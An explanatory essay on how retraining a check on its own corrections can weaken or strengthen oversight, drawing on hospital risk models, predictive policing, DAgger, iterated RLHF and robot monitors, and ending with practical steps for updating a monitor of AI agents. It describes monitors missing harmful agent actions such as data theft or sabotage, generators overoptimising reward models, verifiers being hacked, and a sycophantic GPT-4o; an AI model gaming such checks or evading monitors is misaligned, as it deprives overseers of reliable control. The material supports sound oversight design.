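rating ≈ μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful people of different views find the note. The last term is high when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. If only one political camp likes a note, the last term accounts for the high ratings, and *i*ₙ stays low. X shows a note widely when *i*ₙ is high enough, so a note generally needs support from people who usually disagree.

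The scoring model is a check, and the ratings are the corrections it learns from. Volunteers also earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual status. This is a form of reputation weighting, and it can somewhat reduce the influence of honest dissenters.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting language models write notes alongside people. Human raters would still decide which notes appear, and their ratings would also train the AI writers. X opened a pilot for AI note writers in July 2025. If developers train the writers as the paper proposes, the same ratings will retrain both the generator and the check, so neither can serve as a fixed standard for the other.

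Li and colleagues warn that raters may prefer a polished, persuasive note to an accurate one, and a model trained on those ratings would learn to write such notes. They also warn that human writers may lose interest and leave, that notes may become more alike, and that the volume of AI notes may overwhelm the raters. If AI writers produced ten times as many notes and the number of ratings stayed the same, each note would get a tenth as many ratings on average.

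Requiring agreement across camps is a good defence against partisan raters and organised groups that share a viewpoint, but not against mistakes that both camps make. Raters in both camps could rate a note helpful because it has a neutral tone and a plausible source, if none of them opens the source and sees that it is irrelevant. The share of AI notes rated helpful could then rise while accuracy fell. To detect this, someone would have to check a sample of notes without relying on the ratings.

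### Successful warnings in hospitals

When doctors act on a warning and prevent the outcome, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models that lead to the best treatment can therefore appear the least accurate.

Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same worrying pattern of test results, and 40 of them would deteriorate without extra care. Warnings lead doctors to prevent 10 of the 40 from deteriorating, so the records show that 30 did. A model retrained on those records estimates the risk at 30%. If the hospital issues warnings only above 35%, the next 100 such patients trigger none, and all 40 at risk deteriorate, including 10 whom doctors would have helped. Retraining on these new records will raise the estimate back to 40%, but only because those patients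 were harmed.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, a model predicted which intensive-care patients would die. The researchers assumed that some of its correct warnings led doctors to prevent the death, changed those patients' recorded outcomes to "survived", and retrained the model.

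The researchers set the alarm threshold to keep recall at 90%, so the damage appeared as false alarms. When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining reduced specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raised no alarm, from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, so a hospital that kept its old threshold would probably have missed more dying patients instead.

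Most of the damage came in the first one or two rounds, after which performance levelled off. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 if warnings prevented nothing, 0.48 if they prevented 5% of the deaths they correctly predicted, and 0.41 if they prevented 50%. Going from 5% to 50% lowered specificity less than going from zero to 5%. One reason may be that the simulation also included neglect, by changing the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe. That number didn't depend on how many deaths the warnings prevented, so the results cannot be attributed to successful warnings alone.

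The fall from 0.44 to 0.27, about 39%, is also at the top of the range in the published study. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), one retraining reduced the mortality model's specificity by 9% to 39%.

A successful model can also spoil the training data for a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first used a model to predict acute kidney injury and later trained another to predict death. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. If half of the first model's correct warnings had prevented harm, 185 of those deaths would have been recorded as survivals, and the second model's specificity would have been 0.54 instead of 0.63. A developer could face the same problem when training a new monitor on logs from agents that an older monitor was already guarding, because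 the logs would contain many dangerous attempts that ended without harm.

The researchers tried two repairs. One added a field recording whether staff had acted on a prediction, and the other removed patients from the training data if staff had acted on their predictions. Neither fully restored the retrained model's specificity. Removing patients also discards the cases the model most needs to learn from, because those patients had triggered a warning.

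### False alarms that come true

The opposite loop makes a mistaken prediction look correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. If doctors believe it, they may switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The record then shows a correct prediction, and retraining on it strengthens the error.

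The researchers simulated this with about 31,000 intensive-care stays, in which roughly 10% of patients had died. In the most extreme version, every patient who received a false alarm died. If the model initially raised false alarms for 20% of the patients who would otherwise survive, then among 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway and the model would cause another 180 deaths. A hospital would notice deaths nearly tripling, and Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case. It is more useful for showing which measurements would reveal such a loop than for estimating the loop's size.

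The model's rate of false alarms kept rising, but a team that tracked only AUC would have missed this because AUC stayed stable. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and the ranking hardly changed, but each update shifted the boundary between "will die" and "will survive" so that the model wrongly predicted death for more patients.

Having more original, uncontaminated data slowed the damage. With 100 patients in the original training set, a model that began with a 10% false-alarm rate had reached 26.5% by the time a statistical test detected the loop. With 1,000 patients, the rate was still 10% at detection. Doctors who sometimes relied on their own judgement also slowed the loop. The best repair was to leave out every new patient the model had predicted would die, which worked almost as well as removing exactly the corrupted records.

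In the 2022 study, Adam and colleagues tried to find corrupted records automatically. On an income dataset, their methods identified random labelling mistakes better than chance, but mistakes caused by the model were harder to detect. On a credit-risk dataset, none of the methods detected model-caused mistakes better than chance. A model's own errors fit the patterns it has already learned, so methods that rely on similar patterns have trouble detecting them.

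In that study, the researchers also compared two models that initially corrupted about 10% of negative labels. One had a stricter threshold, while the other made twice as many errors but had a random half of them corrected. The second deteriorated less. Its corrections covered all kinds of error, including those made with high confidence, whereas the stricter threshold removed only borderline errors. This is a reason to review some cases chosen at random as well as those in which a check has low confidence.

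A false alarm from an AI code reviewer can be self-fulfilling in a milder way. If the reviewer warns about harmless code and the developer changes it just to get approval, the record shows that the developer fixed a problem, and retraining on that record makes the warning more likely. This pushes the check towards flagging more, while dismissed alerts push it towards flagging less. Which loop dominates depends on whether people find it easier to dismiss a warning or comply with it.

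### A model on real hospital wards

The best evidence on the size of the clinical loop comes from CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration among patients on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts to find out whether retraining CHARTwatch would be safe. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

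The researchers simulated retraining at several rates of successful intervention. A rate of 10% fitted CHARTwatch best, and at that rate AUC changed by less than 2% at any one retraining, although the losses added up over time. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, AUC fell by 9.5% after one retraining, even though warnings prevented only 5% of the deaths they correctly predicted. The patients and methods differ, so neither figure applies to hospitals in general, but performance seems to decline more slowly when researchers base their assumptions on a real model's alerts. The loss may shrink further if retraining excludes patients who had an alert and then did not deteriorate.

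A hospital also takes a risk by never retraining. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of heart surgery. It quickly went out of date as patients' outcomes improved, and its replacement came 13 years after the original. In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, a model that nobody had updated since 1997 did much worse than one updated on clean outcomes, but better than one updated on outcomes that its own errors had changed.

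Hospitals rarely publish the figures needed to tell which situation they are in. The review *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* found that most studies of deployed models did not report the models' accuracy in use. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines, though a decline can have many causes besides retraining.

Even regular monitoring may not show why a model's predictions diverge from outcomes. Davis and colleagues tracked a model that predicts hospital readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the last year of monitoring, actual readmissions may have been falling relative to predicted ones. This could mean that the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions or that the model was getting worse at predicting them.

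### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they find there, and those records go into the next forecast. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this loop with an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

The urn contains a ball for each crime on record, red for area A and black for area B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only police officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. An area with more balls is likely to get more patrols, which give the officer more chances to find crime there.

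If crime is equally common in both areas, the patrols should end up evenly split. In the urn model, the long-run split is random and depends on the starting balls and the early draws. The officer never gathers enough information about the neglected area to correct the imbalance. If the daily chance of finding a crime is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100%, although B has only 52.4% of the crime.

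Residents also report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, which weakens the loop but does not remove it. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run share of patrols. For areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%, it gives the following results.

| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols sent to area B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
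| 100% | 52.4% |

Even a small weight on independent reports makes a large difference. But the calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. Customers' complaints could serve the same purpose for a monitor of AI agents, but only for harms that customers notice. If nobody reports a certain kind of harm, the monitor learns about it only from its own flags.

Ensign and colleagues also give a correction that leaves the forecasting model alone and filters its input. The more often officers visit an area, the fewer of the crimes they find there enter the records. If area A gets a share *x* of patrols, the filter keeps a crime found in A with probability 1 − *x*, and a crime found in B with probability *x*. New records from the two areas then arrive in the ratio

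*x* · λ_A · (1 − *x*) : (1 − *x*) · λ_B · *x* = λ_A : λ_B

where λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates. The share of patrols cancels out, so the model can learn the true ratio. This is the same idea as dividing clicks by the probability of showing an item, and it has the same limit. An area that no officer ever visits produces no records to correct.

The urn model assumes that patrols find crime without preventing it. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied the effects of patrols in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol, a commercial forecasting system. PredPol divided the map into squares 500 feet wide and sent officers to the 24 riskiest in each district on every shift. In November 2019 the department added two kinds of burglary to the forecasts, which changed the squares assigned to officers. The software kept running the old forecasts in the background, so Jabri could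 compare squares that officers were assigned before the change with similar squares that they would have been assigned after it under the old forecasts.

Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 squares. A patrolled square therefore produces fewer records of these crimes and its forecast should fall, which is the opposite of what the urn model predicts. Suggestive evidence also showed an increase in recorded traffic incidents, as the urn model would predict for offences that officers often find by looking. Whether patrols raise or lower a square's forecast therefore depends on which crimes a department includes in the forecast.

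Patrols also widened racial disparities in arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell, while the disparity in traffic arrests seems to have come from more arrests of Black people. A model can thus help reduce crime while its errors and burdens fall more heavily on one group, which an average accuracy figure would not show.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Theorists call a forecast performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the previous version influenced.

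Suppose 20% of a group of patients would deteriorate without extra care, and doctors give extra care that lowers that rate by half the predicted risk. When the model forecasts 20%, the actual rate falls to 10%, so the retrained model predicts 10%. Doctors then give less extra care, and the rate rises to 15%. The next forecasts are 15%, 12.5% and 13.75%, and they settle at 13.3%. If doctors responded much more strongly, the swings would grow.

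Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β is how quickly the slope of that loss can change. The proof requires a smooth loss with a single minimum, which large neural networks don't have, so it explains the behaviour better than it predicts it for a modern check.

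A stable model can still mislead. The forecast of 13.3% exactly matches the records, but the risk without extra care is still 20%, so a hospital that used the forecast to decide who could safely go without that care would underestimate their risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses the related problem of replacing a risk score that already influences treatment. A monitor could likewise settle on a low estimate of danger that is accurate only while people keep acting on its warnings.

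Some loops involve labels that a model writes itself. Google researchers, for example, began watermarking the output of their translation system so that they could avoid training on it later. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derived a limit on how much bias can build up this way. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k*. If training adds at most δ to the bias already present in its data, then the total added bias never exceeds

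δ · (*m* + *k*) / *m*

The limit is 2δ if people label half of the new examples and 10δ if they label a tenth. If they label none, the formula gives no limit. A steady supply of human labels can therefore keep the loop bounded forever, even if the model keeps adding its own labels.

How the model chooses labels affects δ. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a set of photographs of healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses, in which nothing distinguishes nurses from doctors. A model that always picks the more likely label calls everyone a nurse, and retraining strengthens the bias. A model that picks "nurse" two thirds of the time mislabels more people but keeps the proportions right. In an image classification experiment, retraining on newer data improved accuracy while increasing bias, so a team tracking only accuracy would have approved every update.

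The formula assumes that the *m* human labels are independent of the model. If nine out of ten reviewers simply accept a check's verdict, their corrections belong in *k*, even though a person entered them. The multiplier would then be 10, but a developer who counted every correction as a human label would calculate 1.

### How closely the cases resemble a check on AI

Most of the large losses in this literature come from simulations in which researchers chose how strongly people respond to the model. The studies of YouTube, CHARTwatch and PredPol found smaller or more mixed effects, but none followed successive retrained versions in real use. In one of the few analyses of a loop in commercial data, Malik (2020) found that Zillow's automatic house price estimates amplified pricing errors, particularly when they were too high, according to Adam and colleagues. This evidence suggests that the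 loops are real, but little is known about how fast they develop in practice.

Lower accuracy also doesn't always mean weaker oversight. The model whose false alarms came true warned about too many patients, which wastes care and can kill people, but staff see every warning. A model that has learned from successful warnings to underestimate risk gives fewer warnings, and staff may take the absence of a warning as a good sign. The second failure is worse for oversight, even if both models' benchmark scores fall by the same amount.

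Hospitals can learn about a model's misses more easily than AI developers can, because a patient who deteriorates without a warning still appears in the records. When a monitor lets through a harmful action by an AI agent, often nobody records the harm. The clinical simulations assume that outcomes are known for every patient, so they may be too optimistic as a guide to checks on AI.

An AI developer can sometimes run a blocked command on an isolated copy of the system and see whether it destroys any data, whereas a hospital can't find out what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. This test gives the blocked action a label that doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. It works for a command that might delete a database, but not for a misleading email, whose harm depends on what the recipient would have done.

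## When retraining on corrections makes oversight better

A car that learns to drive by copying a skilled driver gets almost no examples of steering back from the verge, because the driver stays on the road. When the car first drifts, it may therefore drift further. Corrections can fill such gaps in the training data because people make them where the system has gone wrong. They can also keep a check useful while its generator changes.

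### Labels for the situations a learner gets into

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, calculated how many mistakes such gaps can cause. Suppose a task takes T steps, and a learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. When the learner acts alone, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 100 mistakes, which allows for a mistake at every step.

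A small error rate can lead to many mistakes if a learner never recovers from its first one. If the learner is right 99% of the time in the situations the expert encounters, the probability that it is still on track after *t* steps is 0.99ᵗ. Over 100 steps, it gets about 37 wrong on average.

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects labels somewhere else. The learner acts, and an expert gives the right action for every situation it reaches. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. If the learner now errs in 1% of the situations it gets itself into, including those that follow a mistake, it makes 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake on average. More generally, its extra cost compared with the expert is at most about

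*u* · T · ε

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake at a cost of 3, the bound is 3. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* is as large as T, and the bound is back at 100.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game with a track that floats in space. When the learner only copied a person's laps, more data didn't stop it from falling off, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, it no longer fell off. In a version of Super Mario Bros., a learner that only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Learners trained on situations they had got into themselves eventually learned to get unstuck.

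The guarantee has demanding conditions. The expert has to label every situation the learner reaches, including those nothing flagged. The labels also have to be right, because the bound compares the learner with the expert and doesn't account for the expert's mistakes. The testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands would have taught a DAgger learner to approve them too. Some model available to the developer must also fit all the pooled labels well, and the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to *u*T.

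Later theory has narrowed DAgger's advantage. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that a learner that only copies recordings can also keep its total error growing in proportion to the number of steps, T, if it trains with logarithmic loss, which penalises it heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner uses one set of parameters throughout, and that some available model matches the expert exactly. Without further assumptions, interactive labelling can't improve on the worst case. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, partly because it lets a learner explore.

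Another reason a check needs new labels is that its generator keeps changing, and no loss function can supply labels for kinds of output that didn't exist when the developer collected the data. DAgger's theorem is about a learner's own actions, so it doesn't directly cover this case, but the same remedy applies, which is to label the outputs the check now has to judge.

### Four rounds with a retrained reward model

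*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests that remedy on reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a generator against a reward model. The generator overoptimises when its reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. In iterated RLHF, the developer collects new preferences on the latest generator's answers and retrains the reward model before training the generator again.

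The generator had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In place of people, the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the latest generator's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new small reward model on these comparisons. The gold model also scored the generator throughout, so they could see when the small model's reward diverged from the gold score.

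After one round, the gold score fell below zero once training had moved the generator far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar distances, as long as the generator restarted from its original weights each round. The gap between reward and gold score also narrowed. The gains faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

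Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked best. A mixture of old and new preferences the size of a single round did only slightly better than the newest round alone. The old data therefore seems to have helped mainly by adding labels, since by round four the pooled set was four times the size of a single round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling their data, although combining models worked better when the models were larger.

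Restarting the generator each round mattered too. When each round instead continued from the previous round's generator, the generator overoptimised again in round two, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. The same mixture of preferences had worked well with restarts. So a better reward model does not automatically undo what a generator learned from a worse one. This is a concern for live loops such as Composer's, where each update seems to build on the version already in use, though each update may change the model much less than a full round did here.

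Wolf and colleagues chose the gold model so that they could measure overoptimisation exactly, but it is a far more reliable labeller than any human workforce. Its labels were not affected by fatigue or drifting standards, and nobody tried to deceive it. It labelled every pair it received, including pairs that the small reward model scored wrongly with high confidence. The final test also relied on the gold model, so the study shows how well the small models learned its preferences, but not whether people would have liked the answers.

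### Robots that call for help

In robotics, researchers have used human interventions to retrain both a generator (the policy, a model that chooses the robot's movements) and its check (a monitor that calls a person when it predicts or detects trouble). Of all the evidence on learning from corrections, this comes closest to a direct test of retraining both.

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system for robot arms doing household tasks that retrains its monitor on human corrections. In the first round, people watch every run and take over when they see a problem. The monitor has two parts: a classifier that learns to recognise approaching failure from the seconds before each takeover, and a detector that flags situations that differ too much from earlier ones. In the next two rounds, people watch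 only when the monitor calls them. After each round, the researchers retrain the robots' policy and both parts of the monitor.

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested a similar monitor on one task at a time. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used a different monitor, which measures how far a robot's run departs from expert demonstrations. During calibration, the monitor's threshold moves after both missed failures and false alarms.

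| System | Task success | Human help | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task monitor (2023) | With help, 80–98.5% in round two and 83–100% in round three | Same amount as for rival methods | No rate reported |
| Sirius-Fleet (2024) | Without help, up 13% in simulation and 45% on real robots; with help, above 95% | Fell over the rounds | No rate by round |
| ARMADA (2025) | Up 25.9 points over three rounds | Down 23.3 points | 2% and 22% on two tasks |

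These results are good. Robots did more of the work successfully, and in two of the systems they needed less help. But a monitor that had started to miss more problems would also request help less often, so the fall in requests is weak evidence of better oversight until somebody measures how many problems the monitor misses.

Task success is only a partial measure of the monitor's recall, because a steady success rate can hide a large fall in recall once the robots would rarely fail without help. Suppose Sirius-Fleet's robots succeed in 95 of 100 runs with human help and would have failed in 40 without it. People must then have rescued at least 35 of those 40 runs, or 88%. If the policy improves until it would fail in only 10 runs without help, people could rescue as few as five of them and the robots would still succeed in 95.

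Sirius-Fleet has two features that could cause such a fall. Its classifier trains only on the latest round of interventions, and after round one, a failure that the monitor misses leads to no takeover and so gets no label. The monitor's threshold for unfamiliar situations also loosens as people intervene less, on the assumption that the policy has improved, but it would loosen too if operators had become less attentive. Neither problem seems to have done much harm over three rounds with five operators.

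The researchers also tested the monitor by comparing its predictions with the interventions of a person who watched whole runs. The overlap ranged from 45% for turning off a sink tap to 99% for setting a mug in a coffee machine. In the 2023 study, a similar test gave overlap scores of 0.21 to 0.32, where 1 means the person and the monitor marked exactly the same moments. This measure is strict, since two ten-second warnings that overlap by half score only 0.33, so the low scores may reflect early or late warnings as well as missed ones.

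Yu and colleagues measured misses more directly. They set the threshold over 30 runs, then kept it fixed for 30 more. A run counted as a failure if the robot didn't finish in time, whether or not the monitor had raised an alarm. The monitor missed about 2% of failures when the robot poured marbles into a bowl and 22% when it hung a mug on a holder. These figures don't show whether the monitor improved between rounds, but repeating the test each round could.

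### Learning when help is worth asking for

A monitor can also learn to ask less without treating an ignored request as a false alarm. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained a model to predict when a person would step in. The model learns to give a low score to the action the person took in a given situation, and a high score to the robot's current action if the two differ by more than a set amount. The robot asks for help when its action's score passes a threshold.

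As the robot's actions come to match the person's, the scores fall and the requests become rarer. If the robot keeps making the same mistake, the requests stay frequent. In simulated driving and grid-world tasks, this method did 40% better on the burden of human takeovers and on learning efficiency than an earlier method that relies partly on the robot's own uncertainty. The method depends on the person's action being right, and its score is an extrapolation in situations where nobody has stepped in.

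In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an alert policy on how helpful past interventions had been and how much progress the robot made on its own. In a study with people and a physical robot, the policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support without making experts perform worse. Progress without help matters because it provides evidence about the times when the robot didn't ask, which a log of dismissed alerts doesn't.

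### Improving a verifier, then freezing it

A developer can also train a check first and hold it fixed while the generator learns. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on hard mathematics problems. A model that misses the flaw in a solution can often find it when also given a correct solution. The researchers therefore gave one copy of the model both an attempted solution and a reference solution, and trained another copy to produce the same criticism without the reference.

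They froze this verifier and trained a generator to revise its attempts in response to the criticism. The generator was rewarded only if its final answer matched the known one, so it gained nothing from a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. The generator's accuracy on first attempts, with no verifier present, rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on somewhat easier ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already stopped improving this generator, and continuing it for the same number of extra steps brought no gain.

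The trained verifier accounts for only part of the improvement. Across both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the generator worked from its own untrained criticism. The verifier made a bigger difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

This method could make better use of some corrections, such as a developer's rewrite of an agent's faulty code. The rewrite could serve as the reference solution and help a verifier learn where the fault was, whereas a thumbs-down would show only that somebody disliked the code. The rewrite would have to be correct, and Wu and Raghunathan tested the method only on mathematics and science problems with known solutions.

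A fixed verifier can also select the examples a generator trains on. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) used VAL, a program that checks whether a plan works, on puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. When Qwen3-14B was allowed to reason at length, VAL accepted its plans for 24 of 32 puzzles. Salas then trained the same model on those 24 plans to answer without the long reasoning. On 80 new puzzles, the number of accepted plans rose from 1 to 57. Eight repeats of the training gave between 45 and 70 accepted plans.

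The training clearly worked, but there is only weak evidence that VAL's selection was the reason. In the first comparison, on 160 puzzles, a model trained on VAL's choices solved 102, and one trained on plans it had chosen itself solved 69. In eight repeats, training on VAL's choices did clearly better twice and clearly worse once, with no clear difference in the other five. An outside verifier guarantees that the training examples are valid plans, but in this small experiment the model often learned nearly as much from examples it had picked itself.

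The guarantee is probably more useful where bad examples are common. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes robots that try to repair their own failures, with an automatic judge deciding which repairs to keep for training. The repairs worked 70–77% of the time, and the judge correctly identified whether a task was complete 90–95% of the time. If 70 of 100 repairs succeed and the judge is 90% accurate on both successes and failures, it keeps 63 good examples and 3 bad ones. By contrast, when examples were selected because simulated customers expressed thanks, 80% of them were failures.

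A verifier that stays fixed during training can still be inaccurate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, one faulty fixed verifier gave a score of 0.940 at the end of training, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Outside labels can correct this kind of failure. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a language model's verifier reward rose as its correctness fell, until a correction based on audit labels reversed the trend.

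### What separates the successes from the failures

| | Who supplies the labels | Are misses seen? | Is old data kept? | What the final test uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | An expert, for every situation reached | Yes | All of it | Results in the game |
| Iterated RLHF | A simulated labeller | Yes | All of it, in the best version | New instructions, same labeller |
| Sirius-Fleet | Operators who take over | Directly in round one, then only as failed tasks | For the policy, but not for the failure classifier | Task success |
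| ARMADA | Operators and task outcomes | Yes, as failed tasks | All of it | New runs with a fixed threshold |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Reference solutions | Yes | Only one round | New problems with known answers |
| Salas | An exact program | Yes | Only one round | New puzzles, same program |

In all six cases, the labels came from a source that could distinguish good work from bad. Singh and colleagues had the same advantage when they trained a generator and verifier together, because program tests scored both. Developers also have it when they harden a check against attacks written by their own testers. Most of the failures lacked it. Customers thanked an agent without seeing the database it had changed, and an image judge trained on its own labels repeated its mistakes. In the simulated online shop, even good labels weren't enough to make the models' early gains last.

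Whether a check's misses are visible probably matters most. When a mug falls on the table, the failure is recorded even if the monitor raised no alarm, but a coding agent's harmful action often goes unrecorded if the monitor misses it. The robot results are therefore encouraging for checks whose misses soon become obvious, such as a code reviewer that overlooks a bug that then breaks the build. They are much less reassuring for monitors meant to catch data theft or subtle sabotage.

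The case for keeping old data is weaker than the table suggests. Sirius-Fleet discarded its classifier's older labels, and the classifier still worked for three rounds. The hospital model that hid vaccine alerts kept years of old data but had no labels for the alerts it hid. Pooling old and new data also keeps every wrong label in the training set, including any that an attacker submitted.

A test outside the retraining loop lets the developer find out whether retraining has worked, though it doesn't make retraining succeed. Researchers had outside models score the same pictures as the image judge and found that the judge's updates were failing. OpenAI's A/B tests for the sycophantic GPT-4o looked good, but they used thumbs ratings, which the model had trained on. The final test in iterated RLHF was only partly outside the loop, because it used new instructions but the same labeller. If that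 labeller had a blind spot, the reward models could have learned it without the test score dropping.

The favourable experiments were also short. DAgger ran for 20 rounds, iterated RLHF for four, the robot systems for three, and the fixed-verifier experiments for one. A product that updates every five hours completes four rounds in less than a day. In the simulated shop, most of the models declined only after two weeks of nightly training.

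## How to update a check without weakening it

The monitor that flags copies of customer records raises a false alarm whenever an agent copies invented records to the company's test server. Suppose reviewers dismiss about 200 of these flags a month, and the monitor's team wants to get rid of them. In the earlier example, retraining on such dismissals also stopped the monitor from flagging copies of real records. The team can guard against this, but each precaution takes time, requires labels or causes extra false alarms.

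### From dismissals to a proposed rule

The team first needs to know why reviewers dismissed the flags. If the software stores a reason with each dismissal, the team can learn from reviewers who found that the records were invented and leave out those who had no time to look. Asking every time would tire reviewers further, so the team asks about one dismissal in ten. That gives about 20 answers a month, enough to identify the main reason but not the rare ones. A reason behind 5% of dismissals has a 36% chance of not appearing among the 20.

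The team also keeps these corrections out of the coding agents' training data, so that the agents and the monitor don't learn the same mistakes. It assigns each incident as a whole to the agents' training, the monitor's training or the test set, because an agent may make nearly the same copy dozens of times, and near-duplicates in different sets would undo the separation. This is most limiting for rare harms, since a company that divides 30 known leaks equally has only ten for each purpose.

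### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

Reviewers see a monitor's false alarms but not its misses. Corrections that tighten the monitor can therefore take effect within hours, but a person should review any change that loosens it.

The reviewer finds that the dismissed copies were harmless because the files came from a test-data program that generates invented customers, not because they went to the test server. So the reviewer narrows the proposal from "don't flag copies to the test server" to "don't flag copies of files that the test-data program made". Copying a real customer list to the same server would still trigger a flag. If the review takes two weeks, people will deal with about 100 more needless flags in that time.

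The safest way to tighten a monitor quickly is to write a separate rule that can only add flags. The system then flags an action if either the monitor or the rule does, so it still catches everything it caught before. Retraining the monitor's weights to catch one more kind of harm, by contrast, can make it miss something else. An attacker could still exploit quick rules by reporting harmless actions as dangerous, causing so many false alarms that people switch the monitor off. To limit this risk, the team can let each rule expire after two weeks unless a reviewer confirms it.

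Anthropic prevents users from loosening some of the checks in Claude Code's auto mode. It designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own bans. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest allow-rules, because commands that match them would otherwise skip the classifier. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again in other modes.

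These bans protect well against approvals that pile up. They also hinder people who have a legitimate reason to send data out, and some of them will switch to a mode with weaker protection. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users who approve almost every prompt may therefore end up deciding whether to allow some of the actions the classifier rated most dangerous.

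### Testing on sealed cases

The team now tests the narrowed rule on a sealed set of known bad cases, which nobody uses to train or adjust the monitor. The cases come from past incidents, random audits and attacks by the team's own testers. OpenAI built adversarial evaluations from its models' observed failures, and found that improving its models' performance on them led to safer behaviour in production. This is some evidence that old failures help predict new ones. But a case stops being sealed once developers study it to design a fix, so the team has to keep some incidents out of that work.

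To find lost catches that an overall score would hide, the team takes the cases in the sealed set that the old version caught and counts how many the new version misses. If there are 300 such cases and the new version misses none, it could still be missing about 1% of similar cases (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 30 cases, the limit is almost 10%. Most companies don't have hundreds of real examples of a rare harm, so they would have to stage most of the cases.

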